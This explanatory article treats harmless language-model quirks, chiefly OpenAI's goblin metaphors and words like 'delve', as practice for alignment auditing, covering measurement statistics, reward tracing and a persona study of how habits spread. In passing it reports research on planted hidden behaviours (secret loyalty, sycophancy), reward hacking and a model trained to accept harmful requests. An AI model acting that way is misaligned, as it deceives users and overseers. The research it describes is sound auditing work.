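# Harmless quirks of language models as practice for alignment auditing

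## What is a quirk, and why practise auditing on one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up habits that their developers never chose. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often, mostly in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit grew over several later models before staff traced it to a reward used in training. Chatbots also overuse the word "delve" and the sentence pattern "it's not X, it's Y". Newer models swear more than older ones, mostly when they are stuck on a task, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026).

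A goblin in a metaphor does no harm, but it poses a problem that safety researchers care about in more serious cases. Training produced a behaviour that nobody asked for, and the developer had to work out afterwards what it was and where it came from. Researchers call this kind of work alignment auditing. Whether harmless habits are good material for practising it depends partly on how models acquire habits.

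### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in stages, and any stage can introduce a habit. Commercial developers publish little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data from every stage for the family of models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It also released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

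The developer first pretrains the model, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it becomes better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Ettinger and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added a stage of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and a further stage on long documents. The resulting base model continues a text fluently, but it is not yet an assistant and may well follow a question with more questions.

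In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to imitate example responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the method is still next-token prediction, now on pairs of a prompt and a good response. People or other models write those responses, so the training data includes any phrase the writer often uses, along with what the developer intended to teach.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains the model directly on these pairs. For OLMo 2, an earlier family from the same institute, the developers collected candidate responses from 20 outside models and from intermediate versions of the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers used the response with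 the highest average score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one from the rest. No step in this process refers to vocabulary, but if GPT-4o's scores slightly favour a certain phrasing, the preferred responses will contain more of it, and the model will train on that difference.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, called rollouts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the reward signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the general-purpose chat version of Olmo 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning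 is awkward for an auditor because the model can come up with the unwanted phrase itself, and the score can favour it, even if the phrase appears in no dataset.

The last influence on a chat model is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. One system prompt that OpenAI used for an optional ChatGPT personality began by describing "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a habit that comes from it disappears when the developer deletes the prompt, unlike a habit that comes from training.

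### Quirks, model organisms and audits

A quirk is a persistent, recognisable habit of a model that its developers did not intend and that does little or no harm. Natural quirks, such as the goblins, arise by accident in ordinary training. Researchers also train quirks into models on purpose, and these are called planted quirks. Planting a quirk gives researchers ground truth, a known correct answer they can use to score an auditor's finding. Natural quirks often have no such answer, because nobody knows for certain what caused them.

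A model with a planted quirk is one kind of model organism. Biologists use the term for species such as the fruit fly, which they study because it is convenient and well understood. The 2023 post *Model organisms of misalignment*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, brought the term into AI safety, where it meant laboratory demonstrations of failures that could threaten humanity's existence. Researchers now use it more loosely for any model built or chosen to study a particular behaviour under known conditions. The post also described a trade-off that still applies. When researchers steer a model more strongly towards a behaviour, they are more likely to get it, but they learn less about ordinary training from seeing it.

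An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of what a model has learned to do or pursue, and why. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4 before its release, which looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hidden goals, among other things. Anthropic's researchers test their auditing methods on models with planted behaviours, though they acknowledge that these may not be representative of behaviours in real models.

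The behaviours planted in such tests vary widely in how harmless and how visible they are. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models in *AuditBench*, with 14 behaviours between them. Flattery and self-promotion show up in many responses. A secret loyalty to one country may surface only when a conversation turns to a relevant subject, and few people would call it a harmless quirk.

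### The five steps of an audit

Auditing a quirk takes five steps. The first is to notice it, which often happens by luck, when a user complains or a researcher sees the same odd word for the third time in a week. The second is to measure how often it occurs and compare that with how often it should occur.

The third step is to describe the habit by stating when it appears and when it does not. Connor Frank, who studied model swearing for the testing company Vals, described it well in TechSpot's report, saying that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". That is more useful than a swear-word count because an auditor would then know to start with transcripts of failed tasks.

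The fourth step is to trace the habit to the training data or reward signal that caused it. The fifth is to fix it and check the result. The most convincing check is a retraining test, in which the developer removes or changes the suspected data, trains again and sees whether the habit goes away. If the habit stays, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

Telling a model to stop is a much weaker check. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) told twelve models from five companies to avoid markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The headings and bullets almost disappeared, but the em dashes stayed, except in Meta's Llama models, which produced none. Some models kept using em dashes even when explicitly told not to. When such an instruction does work, it hides the habit without showing the auditor what causes it.

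### The case for practising on harmless habits

Quirks are easy to count. A text search finds every "goblin" in a million responses in minutes, whereas deciding whether those responses were subtly dishonest would take a great deal of expert judgement. Quirks are also safe to publish, because a developer can release the data and method behind a verbal habit without showing anyone how to cause harm. Outsiders can then repeat the analysis and challenge it.

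Sometimes the cause can also be found, as it was with the goblins, which gives auditors a rare chance to check whether a method identifies it correctly. Finally, developers can test the explanation by removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the quirk disappears. Nobody depends on the goblins, so this test takes only computing time, and a failed attempt endangers no one.

The main doubt is whether skill at finding harmless quirks carries over to finding dangerous behaviours, which may be rare, hard to recognise, or concealed by the model.

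### Counting a habit

A count of how often a model uses an expression means little without a baseline. Technical writing has to repeat its terms, and a reply to bad news may properly contain reassurance. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the research and of users' complaints, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Frequency alone cannot make something a tic under that definition, so the auditor also has to ask whether each use was called for.

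Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures over the same set of responses:

- Incidence = responses that contain the pattern ÷ all eligible responses
- Unwarranted incidence = responses with at least one unneeded use ÷ all eligible responses

Suppose 80 of 1,000 responses contain "it's not X, it's Y", and readers judge the pattern unneeded in 30 of them. The incidence is 8% and the unwarranted incidence is 3%. A developer who eliminates the pattern entirely also removes it from the 50 responses where it served a purpose.

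*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Mandarin version of the pattern in this way. In its example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful if the user has just reported that a faster processor did not help. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the first half corrects a mistake that no one made. Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts. Of 307 classified uses, only 1.3% were defective, for instance because they rejected something true, while 52.8% were correct but unneeded, so a search for errors alone would have missed nearly all of the problem.

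The comparison with people is less solid. People's uses were unneeded 33.3% of the time, but the collection contained only 33 qualifying uses, so the true human share could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The people also answered different prompts from the models. The models' excess in unneeded uses is therefore more tentative than their excess in frequency, which is large enough to hold despite these problems.

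Length complicates matters further, since a longer answer has more room for any phrase. Peng and colleagues break the density of a pattern into its parts:

density per 10,000 characters = 10,000 × A × B ÷ L

Here A is the share of responses that contain the pattern, B is the average number of uses in those responses, and L is the average length of a response. Two models can have the same density even if one uses the pattern once in many responses and the other repeats it within a few. An auditor would look for different causes in the two cases.

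The human baseline also changes. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes work led by Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who found that "delve", "meticulous" and other words ChatGPT favours became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Human text from 2026 is therefore a contaminated baseline, and careful studies use text from before ChatGPT. Models change even faster. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT, but made statements about what things are not at 12 times the human rate. A model's name doesn't guarantee which model an auditor is measuring, since in September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its services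 without changing the name. Wu and colleagues cite this case as a reason to record the date of every sample.

### How many responses an auditor needs

Many quirks are rare in absolute terms, so an auditor will probably miss them in a short chat with the model. If a word appears in a share p of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a word that appears in 1 of every 1,000 responses, the chance is about 1% with ten responses. The auditor needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

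| Share of responses with the word | Chance of seeing it in 10 responses | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | about 30,000 |

Showing that a habit has grown from one model to the next takes more. OpenAI reported that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, without publishing the rate from which it rose. Assume, purely for illustration, that the word had appeared in 0.1% of responses. A rise of 175% would bring it to 0.275%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of responses needed from each model:

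n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.00275, the formula gives about 9,600 responses per model. If the assumed starting rate were 1%, detecting the same relative rise would take only about 940.

A company with millions of daily conversations already has that many responses. An outside auditor who pays for each response may not, and will do better to find a setting in which the habit is common. If one type of request brings out the word in 5% of responses, 59 responses to such requests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A good description of when the habit appears can therefore save most of the cost of measuring it.

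These figures assume independent responses. Twenty replies from one conversation tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than twenty from separate conversations. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend calculating uncertainty by conversation. They also advise auditors to look for suspicious patterns in one sample and test them in another, because a comparison of thousands of words between two models will turn up some that differ by chance.

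### "Delve", a measured habit with an unsettled cause

The best-known early attempt to move from measuring a quirk towards finding its cause concerned the word "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) studied GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024, and found about 7,300 with statistically significant increases. Many had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", the name of a coronavirus variant. Starting with the steepest increases, they set such words aside until they had 50 that world events did not explain.

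They then had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. GPT-3.5 also used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the human authors had, and these became the study's focal words. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed.

Juzek and Ward considered several possible causes of the habit, from the pretraining text to the model's architecture and RLHF. The focal words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in GPT-3.5's output, which counted against the pretraining text, although OpenAI's actual training data were not available to check. The evidence for RLHF was indirect. Juzek and Ward measured how unpredictable human-written and GPT-3.5-written abstracts were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For the base version, the scores were almost equal (1.62 for human text and 1.63 for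 AI text), but for the chat version, the AI text was clearly more predictable (0.89, against 1.05 for human text). The versions differed mainly in fine-tuning and RLHF, so one of these plausibly contributed to the habit. The test could not separate the two or show that the focal words caused the gap.

A trial with 201 human raters, recruited in India, was inconclusive. They showed no significant overall preference between abstracts with and without the focal words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without it, perhaps because by 2024 they recognised the word as a mark of ChatGPT.

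In a second study that came closer, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and chat versions of a newer Llama model continue the same abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those were also more frequent than in the human originals. Juzek and Ward then recruited participants in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts, one with many of these words and one with few. Participants preferred the version with many in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Even a preference that slight could matter, because preference training adds it up over very many comparisons.

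The result is weaker than it looks. A simple test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but they came from far fewer people, who each judged up to 20 pairs. The study also reports a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but it tests the preference against zero instead of an even split. Tested against an even split, the same figures give a z-value of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96. For pairs with "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise, raters chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time. Because "delve" had become notorious, the researchers had removed every abstract that contained it or another of the original focal words, so the experiment bears on word preferences in general but did not test "delve" itself.

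Work on other habits suggests that no single training stage accounts for all of them. Freeburg found that base models already tend to use em dashes, before any preference training, and attributes this to pretraining text full of markdown. For "it's not X, it's Y", *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) identifies RLHF as probably the decisive source, but infers this from studies of single words. Peng and colleagues had better evidence for the Mandarin version because they could compare checkpoints of open models. The construction became more frequent from the base model to SFT in all five model families, and again after DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint available. Three of the five reward models they tested also tended to score it above a reordered sentence with the same content, even where the context did not call for it.

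The overuse also occurs in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" are among the most overused words in 24 of 34 languages. This fits poorly with a popular explanation, that "delve" came from the raters' regional English. Juzek and Ward had already found no support for that explanation in samples of different varieties of English.

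In their review of October 2026, Wu and colleagues still list the mechanism behind the 2024 findings as unsettled. Neither of Juzek and Ward's studies took the fifth step, which is to remove the suspected preference data and train a model again. They could not have done this for ChatGPT because OpenAI keeps its training data private. Peng and colleagues say that controlled retraining is needed to establish which stage or data causes the rise in the construction they studied.

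## How did OpenAI trace its models' goblins to a reward signal?

Juzek and Ward could only infer what had happened in ChatGPT's training, but OpenAI's staff could look at the rewards, rollouts and training data. On 29 April 2026, the company published an account of how they used that access to explain the goblins.

### From a complaint to one personality

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

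OpenAI did not look for a cause at that point because the numbers "did not look especially alarming". The habit may be older than GPT-5.1. OpenAI links to a Reddit thread as a possible earlier sign. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o chat from November 2024, then frequently in March and April 2025. One person's chats can't establish a rate, but they suggest that later training amplified a word the models already used. That would make sense because reinforcement learning can only reward a word that turns up in rollouts.

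The rise became obvious with GPT-5.4. In March 2026, Hacker News user pants2 reported in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* seeing the creatures in over half of all conversations. One chat contained three mentions of goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI analysed its traffic again and found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personality options. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

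Those two percentages are enough to compare the rates, even though OpenAI didn't publish the rates themselves:

- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- Everything else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

Some of that gap came from the system prompt, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". A model that follows such an instruction will use more whimsical images whatever its training rewarded. The concentration told OpenAI where to look, but it could not show that training was at fault. The change between models is better evidence. A chart in OpenAI's post breaks down the rise in "goblin" from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by personality:

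| Personality | Change in use of "goblin" | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | about 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

The gap between Nerdy and the default personality widened about 24-fold from one model to the other. An unchanged Nerdy prompt could not explain that increase, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompt changed between the two models. Its staff came to suspect the training that teaches a model to follow personality instructions.

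### Comparing rollouts with and without goblins

In reinforcement learning a model can produce many rollouts for the same task, some of which will mention a goblin by chance. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. They looked at how each reward signal scored the two groups. In its simplest form the calculation for one reward signal is:

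uplift = average score of rollouts with a creature word − average score of rollouts without one

Suppose a model explains a printer fault eight times and mentions a gremlin in two of the explanations. If those two score 0.80 on average and the other six score 0.70, the uplift is 0.10. Comparing answers to the same task matters because answers about fantasy games will mention goblins more often than answers about tax, and may also score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

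The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score responses with the creature words higher than responses without them. A reward unaffected by those words would do so in about half.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with a positive uplift in 16 of them. If positive and negative uplift were equally likely and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be much less likely to arise by chance. The staff picked this signal out of several, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely, but they already had reason to suspect this one.

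A bigger gap is that OpenAI doesn't report the size of the uplift. A dataset counts equally towards the 76.2% whether its uplift was tiny or huge. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, but it publishes no scores, so outsiders can't judge how strongly the reward favored them. Outsiders also don't know what happened in the other 23.8% of datasets, where the uplift was zero or negative.

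The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself. A response with a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with "problem" in the same rollout and score it again, much as Peng and colleagues reordered sentences to test reward models on the Mandarin construction. The habit could have grown either way, because training makes everything in a high-scoring rollout more likely, including a word that merely appeared alongside the jokes. But the distinction matters for the repair, because if the reward favours playfulness in general, a developer who penalises goblins may get some other playful tic instead.

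A month earlier, another OpenAI team had published a way to examine a reward model without having a suspect word in mind. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write plain-English grading guidelines that would lead a second model, judging pairs of responses, to agree with the reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the resulting guidelines favoured concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies" crept in, and an affirmative, confident tone. The method finds broad preferences like these, but it would probably not have named a single uncommon word, because the guidelines have to cover a whole domain of responses. The rollout comparison can detect a preference for a single word, but only after somebody has noticed the word.

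### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the goblins appeared in responses outside the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblins went from 1% to 3% of Nerdy samples, they might go from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other responses.

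The matching curves are good evidence for transfer, but other parts of the training also progressed over the same period. A second run without the Nerdy reward would test for transfer directly, but OpenAI reports no such run. The figures for the released models are also hard to reconcile with the curves, because they didn't grow in the same proportion. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" grew about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6-fold under the default one. OpenAI doesn't discuss this difference. Perhaps the curves cover only one stage of training, or the test prompts differed from what users type.

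Reinforcement learning may not have been the only route. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers use model-generated rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes more likely still to produce the word.

A modest preference for rollouts that mention goblins can quickly make goblins conspicuous if each model's rollouts help train the next. Suppose that 1% of rollouts mention a goblin, that developers are twice as likely to reuse a rollout with a goblin as one without, and that each new model mentions goblins at the same rate as its training data. The rate would be about 2% after one round and about 7% after three. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose rollouts for reuse.

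OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found "many datapoints" containing "goblin" or "gremlin", but it gave no count and no comparison with the data for earlier models. The search makes the feedback loop plausible but doesn't show how much those examples added to the habit. Press reports tended to be less cautious than OpenAI. For instance, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported as fact that a feedback loop had spread the habit to other modes, whereas OpenAI wrote that later training "can spread or reinforce it elsewhere".

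Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. To measure the habit accurately, an auditor would have had to search for more than the two original words without counting every animal. The range of words also suggests that the training had favoured a type of joke more than any particular word.

### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

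OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became much rarer in the responses of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Based on the published shares, goblin mentions would fall by about two thirds if Nerdy's former users switched to other personalities and got goblins at the ordinary rate. Retiring Nerdy removed the setting where most of the goblins appeared but didn't change the model's weights, so the fall is little evidence of what had gone wrong in training.

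The company then removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet its users saw more goblins than GPT-5.4's users had. Because the prompt that first brought out the habit was gone, this is the clearest sign in the case that training had built the habit into the weights.

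Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to the standing instructions there. The line, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The list of tic words that OpenAI published the next day contains the same six creatures, plus frogs. The instruction only hides the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to talk about goblins again.

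OpenAI has not published a retraining test that separates the two suspected causes, the reward and the training data containing creature words. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if a later model never mentioned goblins, nobody could tell which change had worked. Separating the causes would take four otherwise identical training runs: one with both, one with only the reward, one with only the data, and one with neither. That would be very expensive for a model of GPT-5.5's size, though a much smaller model might be enough to check the mechanism. Outsiders can't run the test on OpenAI's reward, which is private, but they can train a similar habit into a model by other means, as *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) does with example responses written under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt.

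No goblin rate for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 seems to be public. The closest evidence is OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, which warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It suggests an instruction against stock expressions such as "delve" and "Bottom Line:". None of the listed expressions involves a creature, which is a weak hint that goblins no longer bother many developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has joked about a GPT-6 "with extra goblins", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon*.

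Users had originally complained about overfamiliarity, and Bogdanovici points out in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI never says what became of it. Overfamiliarity arguably matters more to users than goblins do, but OpenAI investigated the part of the complaint that a text search could find. Any audit that starts from a word that is easy to search for risks neglecting the more important problem in the same way.

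### What outsiders guessed

Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that OpenAI had published the Codex instruction on GitHub as part of Codex's open-source code. A Twitter user's post about the instruction spread quickly, and people began to guess at the reason for it. OpenAI explained it a day or so later. The episode became an accidental test of how well people without access to a model's training can explain a natural quirk.

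*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several of the guesses. Others come from the Hacker News thread in March and from press reports.

- The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a model trying too hard to write well becomes fixated on one or two tricks. A couple of human raters "must have been really into" goblins, and training had then given their approval too much weight.
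- Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, half-hoped that the raters simply loved goblins.
- Andy Ayrey, an artist who works with language models, thought that heavy training on code was responsible. Good engineers talk of "cursed" behaviour when software fails mysteriously, and the model might have extended that way of talking to everything else.
- The Twitter user qorprate proposed that goblins gave the model a safe way to reason about its own tendency to cheat on rewards.
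- On Hacker News, one user argued that "gremlin" packs a lot of meaning about hidden complexity into one word. Another suspected a deliberate watermark. A third, in pants2's thread, said such words might be common in the training text or "positively reinforced during alignment tuning".
- Some users thought that "goblin" was the model's name for itself, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*.
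- A LessWrong commenter doubted that there was a quirk at all. Perhaps a tester had seen "gremlin", an old term for a mechanical fault, and mistaken it for a strange fixation. Someone replied that this would not explain the pigeons and raccoons.

Alexander came close in expecting a stylistic trick that training had over-rewarded, as OpenAI found. But he blamed human raters, and OpenAI doesn't say whether people or another model supplied the Nerdy scores. The Hacker News comment about reinforcement during tuning, posted more than a month earlier, came close too. Neither mentioned ChatGPT's personality setting.

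More importantly, nobody outside OpenAI could show that one of these guesses was better than the rest, because that required the rollouts and their scores. The engineering explanation, for example, sounded reasonable, but a Hacker News user with 20 years in the job replied that the phrase had never come up at work. Outsiders could more easily check whether the habit existed. Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models in its own traffic and confirmed the trend. This traffic was useful because it came from real conversations and reached GPT-5.5 without the instruction that banned goblins.

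### Ten replies per question

The author of the LessWrong post tried to bring out the habit by experiment. In about an hour, the author put a few short questions to five GPT models through OpenAI's programming interface, collecting ten replies from each model to each question. Each question ran once with no system prompt and once with the Codex prompt, which contained the ban. The results without a system prompt were as follows:

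| Model | "Creature that starts with G", one word | Favourite word "g…n", one word | What to discuss about fantasy and adventure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With the Codex prompt, "goblin" appeared four times in 50 answers to the creature question and never in answers to the other two questions. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt.

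The author called this a "surface-level study" but argued that the results counted against RLHF as the explanation, because goblins that came from RLHF should have shown up here. The author leaned slightly towards "a weak state sometimes elicited by coding personas" instead. A commenter soon posted a link to OpenAI's explanation and noted that Alexander seemed to have been right.

The main problem was the choice of questions. The models' habit was to use goblins as metaphors while explaining something else, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Asking for a creature that starts with G measures which one a model names first, which turned out to have little to do with the habit, as the table suggests. GPT-5.2 produced by far the most goblins in the one-word tests and GPT-5.5 produced none, whereas in ChatGPT the word became much more common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and more common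 again with GPT-5.5.

The experiment's settings also made goblins less likely to appear. Two thirds of the goblins had appeared under the Nerdy prompt, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than a month earlier, and neither of the author's two conditions replaced it with anything similarly playful. The Codex condition even told the model to avoid goblins. Running the Codex prompt with and without that instruction would have been more informative.

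The one open-ended question, about fantasy, left room for a goblin, but ten replies per model can rule out only a very common habit, as the sample-size table in the previous section shows. Fantasy was also an odd topic, because a goblin may be relevant there.

Users who did see goblins describe different conditions. One LessWrong commenter had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and told it that the goblins were welcome, after which they appeared every other turn. Barron Roth, a product manager interviewed by the Wall Street Journal, counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins, including one where the model called a flaw in some code a "classic little goblin". Long technical conversations with a playful assistant would have been a better place to search, as users' complaints had already suggested.

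The author's inference would have been weak even with thousands of replies, because it assumed that a habit from RLHF would show up everywhere. OpenAI had rewarded this habit under a single personality prompt, and it remained far more common there than elsewhere. The author was partly right that the habit depended on the persona, but wrong to treat this as an alternative to a cause in training, since training had tied the goblins to a persona.

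## Why does a rewarded habit spread to other settings?

OpenAI applied its goblin-friendly reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins more often without that prompt. Some spread of this kind is unsurprising, because a system prompt is just text at the start of the model's input, and the same weights process every input. A training step that makes a rewarded response more likely after the Nerdy prompt therefore also changes, by a little or a lot, what the model does after every other prompt. The reward does nothing to prevent this because it never scores the responses to those other prompts.

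It is harder to explain why habits spread unevenly. Some habits learned under one prompt appear everywhere, while others rarely appear under other prompts. In October 2026, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues proposed an explanation in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*.

### A default persona under every prompt

Without a system prompt, a chat model behaves as a helpful assistant, which Zhao and colleagues call its default persona. A system prompt can give it a local persona, such as a world-weary detective. They hypothesise that the default persona still influences behaviour under local ones. If a training prompt leaves the model close to its default persona, training changes something that all prompts share, and the habit spreads. If the prompt takes the model far from the default, training mostly changes something specific to that prompt.

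A small experiment motivated the idea. Without using a system prompt, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to accept harmful requests. It went from accepting none to accepting all of them. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse such requests suppressed most of this new default behaviour, but the model still accepted 26.2%.

To measure spread, the researchers define the narrowness of a habit:

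narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

After training on goblin responses under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Meta's Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under that prompt and an average of 50.5% under others, excluding prompts that explicitly asked for goblins. The narrowness is the difference, 9.6 percentage points, so the habit had largely carried over to other prompts. A low narrowness can also mean that the model barely learned the habit, so an auditor needs both rates to interpret it.

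### Does distance from the default predict spread?

The main experiment covered mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). For the goblin behaviour, Qwen3-4B answered thousands of ordinary questions with a prompt that combined the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include a goblin. When asked the time in Perth, it mentioned "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The sycophancy examples showed an assistant praising users for correct arithmetic, and the experiment tested whether the trained model would also confirm wrong answers. The reward hacking test measured whether the model wrote code that passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones.

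The researchers trained 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours, 15 training prompts and two base models. The prompts included the helpful-assistant line, an amnesiac persona, an angel persona and a string of random characters. For each behaviour, the training examples stayed the same and only the prompt before them changed, so differences in spread had to come from the prompt or from chance.

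Before this training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran the model on 10,000 pieces of web text under each prompt and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of the input. They then compared each prompt's average with the default's using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two, and took the mean of this distance over a band of middle layers.

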